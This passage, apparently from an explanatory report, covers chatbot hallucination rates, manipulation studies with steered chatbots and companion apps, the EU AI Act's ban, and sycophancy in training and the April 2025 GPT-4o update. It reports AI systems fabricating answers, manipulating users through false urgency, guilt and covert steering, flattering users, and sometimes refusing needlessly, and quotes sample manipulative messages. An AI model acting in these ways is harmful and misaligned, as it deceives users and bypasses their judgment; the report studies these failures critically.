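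| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The formula makes guessing worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. Stating the threshold openly matters because the right value depends on the use. A guess made with 60% confidence may be welcome in a pub quiz, but a pharmacist would want a threshold closer to 0.99, where a wrong answer loses 99 points.

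This half of the account is weaker than the half about pretraining. Guessing clearly raises scores on these tests, but the 2025 paper doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in finished products comes from that incentive, or how much would disappear if the tests changed. It reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. That shows post-training can damage calibration, but not that the scoring of popular tests caused the damage. The team repeated the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and proposed "open-rubric" tests.

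### What company documents repair and what they leave

Most companies that worry about hallucination start with retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. This directly addresses the problem of rare facts, because the shop's returns policy no longer has to appear in the training text. The customer can still get a wrong answer if the search misses the policy, the document is wrong or the model misreads it.

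The search may find the wrong document. If the shop also sells refurbished laptops under different terms, a question about "my laptop" could bring up either policy. Google's answer about bees was a similar failure, since the system found a page on the subject but treated a joke as a factual report.

The document may be out of date, like the shop's old 30-day policy. An answer based on it can be fluent, quote it accurately and link to it, which makes the answer more convincing than one invented from memory.

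Even when a model is given the right document, it may misstate the contents. The shop's chatbot could report the 30 days but omit the condition that the box must still be sealed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a study of how well models summarise documents, found that they still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for this use of retrieval.) Some of the researchers work for Vectara, a company that runs a leaderboard for this kind of error, so they have a stake in the problem, but the finding agrees with reports from elsewhere.

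Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a hospital study of a generative AI tool linked to electronic patient records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of the record. The omissions may be harder to catch than the inventions, because a doctor can look up a suspicious detail but may have no reason to check for an allergy that the summary leaves out.

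Finally, the documents may not contain the answer, and the model may supply one anyway. If the shop's policy doesn't mention gifts, the model may answer a customer's question about returning one by describing what shops usually do. Kalai and colleagues point out that standard scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which a file upload fails without warning and the assistant analyses the missing file anyway. In an OpenAI test that Hetzscholdt cites, the company's o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. o3 is now an old model, and Hetzscholdt says training against this behaviour is still uneven from one version to the next.

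These failures need different checks. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passage will expose a misreading or an invention, and software can do much of that work. It won't catch an answer drawn from the wrong document or an outdated one, because the answer matches its source. To prevent those errors, someone has to maintain the collection, remove old versions and decide which document governs which question.

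### Current rates

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 90%. Most of this spread comes from differences in test questions and ways of counting hallucinations.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, launched a revised version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, and publishes the results as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two other tests concern software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how many of the packages named by five models do not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models about packages and other code that the researchers knew did not exist. Aigazine, a news site, reports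 figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model. For those figures, an AI grader with web access checked the model's answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations.

| Source | What counts as an error | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | a wrong answer to a factual question | questions the model did not get right | 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest |
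| *The Range Shrinks* | an invented package name | all package names mentioned | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *The Range Shrinks* | a response with an invented package | all responses | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| *Refusing the Impossible* | fabrication about a nonexistent package for JavaScript (npm) | all prompts about such packages | 94% across 17 models |
| Aigazine | an incorrect claim | all claims | 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking |
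| Aigazine | a response with a major error | all responses | 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking |

Artificial Analysis's 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. On 4% of those, it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none, so the figure does not mean that 96% of its answers are correct. A model that refused every question would score 0%, the best possible rate. The third-best rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which, as its name indicates, is a very small model and unlikely to know more than the leading ones.

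Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the same test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of all questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. This suggests that Fable has broad knowledge but often guesses when it lacks the answer. The net score subtracts one point for each error, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. If it subtracted three points, Fable's score would fall to about 43, and a less knowledgeable model that abstained more could score higher.

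The unit of counting can reverse a ranking. In *The Range Shrinks*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages of the five models per package name but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused 32% of the prompts and a refusal counts as a response without an invented package. GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate is 0.8% per claim but 5.8% per response, partly because a response contains many claims. If each of eight claims has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 6%.

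Trap questions produce far higher rates because every one of them invites an error. The 94% in *Refusing the Impossible* shows what happens when a programmer already has a false name in mind, and is no guide to how often models invent names by themselves. The figure also varies with the type of code, down to 33% for nonexistent functions in Java. Size helped less than one might hope, since the five largest models still fabricated on 87% of the npm prompts. (Agreeing with a user's mistake is a problem in its own right, which the section on sycophancy takes up.)

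It is therefore hard to say how fast models are improving. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking are better than those for the two versions before it. But the best model in *The Range Shrinks*, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of its package names, about the same as the 3.59% for the best model in a similar study from 2024. The five models in *The Range Shrinks* were not the strongest available in 2026, so this is evidence of slow progress on one task among cheaper and mid-range models, and weaker evidence about the field as a whole. A company choosing a model would learn more by testing models on a few hundred of its own customers' questions than from any of these tables.

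### Small rates and large numbers

A customer-service chatbot that gives 50,000 answers a day, 0.8% of them false, gives 400 false answers a day, or 146,000 a year. If an automatic check caught nine out of ten, about 14,600 a year would still reach customers. How many of these do damage depends on whether customers notice the errors and what they do next.

The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly across questions. Of the 270 prompts in *Refusing the Impossible*, 11 fooled all 17 models and another 22 fooled all but one, while only 10 fooled none. Similarly, the shop's chatbot might be right 99% of the time overall but wrong nearly every time a customer asks about an opened box. The average would hide this, as would a spot check of 50 random conversations. Clustering also makes a second model a poor check, since a question that fools one model is quite likely to fool the other.

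### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Some researchers think language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well should produce some false facts even under ideal conditions. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" because flaws in the training data, the training process and the checks on output can line up. Shao expects hallucinations to last as long as models work by predicting the next word.

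Kalai and Vempala also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which limits the claim to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem allows this because such a system no longer imitates how often people state an answer, so it is not calibrated in the required sense. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but argues that a model can abstain from those. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that next-word prediction is to blame, because the same pressure would act on any model fitted to the distribution of human text, however it produced its words.

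The reply is right about what is possible. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% suggests that abstention can also work well in a general-purpose model, at least on factual questions. But the calculator and database avoid errors by doing almost nothing that people want from a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

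Abstention also helps only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of its prompts and still invented one in twenty of the package names it mentioned. Many of its refusals therefore probably denied users a good answer without preventing a bad one. It seems that a general-purpose chatbot can't eliminate hallucination without refusing more often than users would accept.

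A narrow system is more likely to avoid falsehoods. The shop could limit its chatbot to questions that the current returns policy answers and send the rest to staff. Customers would wait longer, and the shop would pay for more staff time. Someone would still have to replace the policy file whenever the rules changed, because an outdated "30 days" in an official document would not make the model uncertain.

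## Manipulation: influence that gets round a person's judgment

Even if the electronics shop removed every false sentence from its chatbot's answers, the chatbot could still harm customers. It might use only true statements to make someone anxious or ashamed enough to buy a warranty they had sensibly declined. This is manipulation, which means influencing a person by getting round their reasoning instead of offering them reasons and evidence.

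### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

Most attempts to influence people are not manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, and treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and sound reasons, which work only if they hold up under the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

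Suppose a customer wants to cancel the shop's repair plan. The chatbot deceives the customer if it deliberately causes a false belief, for example by warning falsely that cancelling voids the laptop's guarantee. Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation. The shop coerces the customer if it refuses to return a laptop it is repairing until the customer renews. The customer may still reason well, but the shop has taken away the other options. If the chatbot lists "keep my plan" above "cancel", that is a nudge, which changes how the options are arranged but leaves them all available.

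Manipulation can cause process harm, which is the bypassing of a person's reasoning, and outcome harm, which is leaving the person worse off. If a chatbot frightens a customer into buying a laptop warranty that later pays for a repair, the customer has suffered process harm but not outcome harm.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails. That is hard to accept when a customer laughs at a manipulative message and leaves, since the customer's judgment worked. Developers still have a practical reason to count failed attempts, because they can observe what a model writes before they release it, while most outcomes come later.

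### Whether manipulation requires intent

Akbulut and colleagues use a definition of manipulation in which the manipulator acts deliberately, which fits ordinary speech. If a doctor delivers bad news clumsily and panics a patient into a rash decision, few people would call it manipulation.

The European Commission takes the opposite view in its February 2025 guidelines on practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The guidelines cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A model may learn manipulative techniques from training text that contains many examples of them, or from human feedback that rewards them.

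Whether manipulation requires intent matters a great deal when the influence comes from a model. Suppose the shop trains its chatbot to maximise renewals of the repair plan, and the chatbot learns that customers renew more often when it makes them feel guilty. Nobody at the shop thought of using guilt. If manipulation requires intent, an investigator must either find that intent in the model, which is difficult and contested, or conclude that the customers were not manipulated, even though a cynical manager might have written the same messages. If it does not require intent, the investigator can work from the transcripts and their effects, but may count some accidents as manipulation.

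Akbulut and colleagues cite a paper by Michael Klenk whose title suggests a position in between, describing online manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". The shop was careless in the everyday sense, since it rewarded renewals and never checked how the chatbot obtained them.

The view that manipulation doesn't require intent works better for identifying harm, because the customer's reasoning is bypassed whether or not anyone meant to bypass it. Intent is more useful for deciding how much to blame the people involved. Even Akbulut and colleagues, who use the word "deliberately", measure manipulation by looking for certain tactics in the model's text. The next section covers flattery that nobody instructed the model to produce, which raises the same question about intent.

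### Four messages from a shop's chatbot

Specific messages make the definition easier to judge. Suppose the shop also runs evening courses in photo editing, and its chatbot sells places on them.

A chatbot selling a course tells a hesitant customer that only two seats are left when there are twelve. If there really were two, the message would be fine, because scarcity is a good reason to book quickly. The false message resembles rational persuasion, but the hurry it creates leaves the customer less time to discover that it is false. It is manipulation if the shop ordered the message or if the chatbot learned by itself that such messages sell courses. If the booking system reported two seats by mistake, "error" is a better word, although the customer feels the same pressure.

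Another customer asks what the course is like. The chatbot accurately praises the small groups and the experienced teacher but leaves out the poor parking. This is ordinary persuasion, because customers expect a seller to praise its goods and can ask about drawbacks. It would become manipulation if the chatbot posed as an impartial adviser, since the customer could then infer from its silence that there were no drawbacks. Leaving out that the course requires €300 of software would also be much worse than leaving out the parking. As the European Commission notes, the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

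A third customer mentions that their laptop battery has swollen. The chatbot replies that the battery could catch fire and that the customer should stop charging it. The message is frightening, but the fear matches the danger and draws attention to a good reason to act. The same warning about a healthy battery, sent to sell a new laptop, would be manipulative. Anyone who counts appeals to fear to measure manipulation therefore has to check whether the danger is real.

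The last customer is cancelling a place on the course, and the chatbot writes, "After all the help I've given you, you're leaving?" This is the clearest manipulation after the invented shortage of seats. The chatbot's past help has no bearing on whether the customer should take the course, and the message can only work by making the customer feel bad. It is not deception, because it contains no false claim, or coercion, because the customer can still cancel with one click.

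### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro manipulates and whether it changes what people think and do. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the United States (3,749 participants), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762). Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. With explicit steering, its instructions included particular manipulative tactics to use. With non-explicit steering, it received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation. Everyone then gave their view again and decided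 whether to act on it.

In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to consult an adviser and whether to stake a small real bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with less risk of side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

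A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A model with a hidden goal therefore sometimes uses manipulative tactics without being asked to. Every model in the experiment had a hidden goal, so the 8.8% figure is not a rate for ordinary conversations.

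Each study measured success in four ways: whether people strengthened a view they already leaned towards, switched sides, took a step such as signing a petition, or committed money.

| Subject | Model compared with flip cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | more effective on three of the four measures | no significant difference |
| Finance | more effective on three of the four measures | more people strengthened their view; otherwise no significant difference |
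| Health | non-explicit steering strengthened fewer views; explicit steering made more people switch | more people switched sides |

In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with manipulative tactics without making the model significantly more effective. The type of tactic seemed to matter more than how many the model used. Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to end with the participant agreeing with it, while those in which it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the participant was already resisting.

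On health, unlike the other subjects, people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information it was given. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other subjects. The cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were presented as reviews from focus groups. Whatever the cause, testing a model on investments is a poor guide to what it will do with medical questions. Results from one country may not apply in another either, since participants in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

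The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from manipulation, because it had no comparison group in which a model argued openly and honestly. People may have changed their minds because the model gave them good arguments. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy.

The stakes were also low. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants risked a few dollars at most, since researchers cannot ethically trick people into serious losses. The results could overstate or understate how well manipulation works outside the study. People may be much more careful with their savings than with a small bonus. But a real manipulator could target someone lonely or in debt and continue for months, whereas these participants had one conversation.

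### Chatbots that steer purchases

A shop has an obvious motive to use its chatbot to manipulate customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive after the experiment. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

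| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did, and the effect was about the same in all five models. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy. Most people noticed none, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias.

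The most worrying result is that the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, because disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden advertising. The experiment does not show whether the chatbot got round people's judgment even when they were on guard, or whether they knew about the sponsorship, liked the book anyway and did not mind, which would be ordinary persuasion.

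Harm to the participants is harder to find. When they were offered a dollar in place of their book, similar shares kept the book in every condition, between 30.3% and 38.7%. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search condition. Some people evidently objected to the steering, but most who had wanted their book still did. The steering caused process harm but little outcome harm, as one might expect with a free book. A chatbot that steered people equally well towards expensive loans could do much more damage.

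### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps replied when a user said goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, chatting briefly and then saying it was leaving.

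Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the companion would suffer, and some tempted the user to stay with a secret or a photograph. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a social purpose. One app is not enough to prove that the business model causes the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

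The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, they sent 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds on average. When it replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The guilt appeal, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", was the weakest of the five tactics, with 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

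Questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to guilt or enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. So the companion's messages kept people talking without giving them something they enjoyed. The weak result for guilt agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' correlations, but both studies used short conversations with unfamiliar chatbots, and guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

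Losing a minute and a half matters little. The danger is that it happens repeatedly, or to people who already depend on the app, and this experiment measured neither. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. That gives companies some reason to stop using them, but less reason to stop hinting at a secret, which kept people on the app longest and provoked little hostility.

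### How far chatbots can move people

These studies don't establish how strongly a chatbot can influence people. Two large studies from 2026 seem at first to have opposite results.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

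The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters whom they had coached in the meantime.

The researchers had told the models to persuade by giving information. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The unrestricted models made roughly 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and a person cannot check many of them in that time. Persuasion of this kind may get round people's judgment by overloading it, even if each message looks like a rational argument.

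In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

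Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of attitudes, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

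The covert version rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances, 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. This explains only part of the gap between the covert and open versions, because a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. If the whole covert effect fell on the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

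The comparison probably also favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its 21-point effect immediately, and that effect would probably shrink over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The two studies are compatible because chatbots are very persuasive when a conversation is about the issue, but most conversations are not about politics. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues supports this. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a hidden instruction to present social media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income.

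A shopping assistant can start steering right away, because the customer arrives with a decision to make and asks for advice. That is probably why covert steering worked much better in the bookshop than in the political experiment. The 1-point result is not a reason to worry less about chatbots that sell things, recommend treatments or advise on investments.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and its first prohibition concerns manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a case must meet four conditions at once:

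- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently
- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to

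A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

The Commission reads the word "purposefully" as describing the technique, not as requiring intent, and the system may have learned that technique by itself. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Hallucinations usually fall outside it too, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and the system is not used in a sensitive area such as health or elections.

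The fourth condition excludes most of the examples in this section. The invented shortage of seats is deceptive and changes the customer's decision, but the loss is only the price of an evening course. The participants in the bookshop lost almost nothing, and the companion apps' farewells took about a minute of users' time. The Commission does give a companion app as an example of potentially significant harm, but that app makes users emotionally dependent to the point of suicidal behaviour.

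The Act does not define "significant", so regulators must judge each case on its facts. The guidelines allow for psychological harm that builds up over time, so the Act could cover an app that wears down the same user every night. Harm spread across many people is harder to bring under the Act, because the effect on each individual must be significant. If a chatbot tricked a million customers out of €5 each, the €5 million total would not obviously be enough. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller harms partly because these can add up across a society.

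There is a reasonable case for the high threshold. Testing or paperwork cannot make a practice lawful if Article 5 prohibits it, and without this threshold the article might catch a good deal of advertising. Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages that open the Act, says that common and legitimate commercial practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Other laws also cover lesser cases. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, so the false message about seats could well be illegal even if it causes no significant harm.

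The AI Act's ban does little about process harm, and regulators may have trouble proving a serious outcome before it happens. The ban's practical effect is still hard to judge. A year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

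## Sycophancy: agreement that misleads

A chatbot can also mislead people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Sycophancy usually pushes people further in the direction they were already going, so they have little reason to notice it, whereas manipulation often pushes them towards something they had not planned to do.

### A dismissal already decided on

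Suppose a manager at the electronics shop tells a chatbot, "I've decided to dismiss a salesperson who has missed the sales target three months in a row. Is that the right decision?" The chatbot replies that three missed targets are a legitimate concern, that poor performance can demoralise a team, and that delaying a hard decision causes problems too.

All of this is true, but the reply leaves out questions that might have changed the manager's mind, such as whether the other salespeople also missed their targets, whether anyone had warned this one, and what employment law requires. If the manager had asked what to consider before dismissing someone, the same chatbot would probably have listed them.

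The manager is now more confident without having learned anything relevant, and may not ask a colleague. The checks that catch hallucinations would not help, because no sentence is false.

### How ratings can reward agreement

A model can learn to flatter users even if its developers don't want it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it on examples of ideal answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

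One common reward signal comes from people comparing answers and choosing the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. It can then score far more answers than people could read, and the assistant learns to write answers that score well.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the manager's question, and 55 prefer the supportive one to one that includes a question about warnings. A preference model trained on these choices will score support slightly higher. Over many thousands of prompts, the assistant then gets a slightly higher reward each time it agrees. Nobody finds out whether the dismissal was fair, because people rate an answer before anyone has acted on it.

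People's preference for agreeable answers seems to be modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade answers for agreeableness in three public collections of human ratings. In one of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries.

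Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. Ratings therefore don't always reward flattery, and a developer's choice of raters and instructions affects whether they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding even deserved agreement may train a model to agree more generally.

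### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a routine update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that, besides complimenting users, the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

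OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company gave their approval more weight. User approval was a poor test for sycophancy, since people are likely to enjoy a model that flatters them.

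OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

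No attacker was involved, and the model did what its training had rewarded. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for flattery, so the update would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent. It is plausible but unproven that the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the signal's effect from those of the other changes.

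### Other sources of agreement

Much of a model's sycophancy may arise before developers train it on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after the preference training that followed. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

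This does not fully rule out human ratings as a cause. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so human ratings may have had an indirect influence. The three models are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version sometimes did. In a test by Yang and colleagues, however, base models often abandoned correct answers. The results may conflict because base models, which are built to continue text rather than hold a conversation, are hard to test.

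Yao and colleagues' result suggests that sycophancy comes from post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples as well as training on ratings. A developer who corrected only the ratings could therefore leave much of the sycophancy in place. Yang and colleagues also conclude that developers, who choose the training examples, cannot put all the blame on their users' tastes.

### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

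Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often conversations with a chatbot could distort people's thinking or actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, using language models to classify them so as to protect users' privacy. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which the shop's manager could suffer in turn:

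- **Beliefs:** the chatbot confirms the manager's unfounded suspicion that the salesperson is missing targets on purpose.
- **Value judgments:** the manager asks whether the dismissal is fair and adopts the chatbot's verdict without thinking it through.
- **Actions:** the manager sends a dismissal letter exactly as the chatbot wrote it, although it is harsher than the manager would want to be.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were rarer.

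The potential for distortion was much higher in conversations about personal subjects. Counting moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion, Sharma and colleagues found this potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. When users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement with what they already thought, and outright invention was rare.

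The study mostly measures the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that created by a doctor's power over a patient, which exists even if the doctor uses that power well. They also found some signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

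In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs were also rated better than average, while those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret, were rated worse. Users can hardly mark an answer down for a distortion they haven't noticed, so training on thumbs-up ratings is risky.

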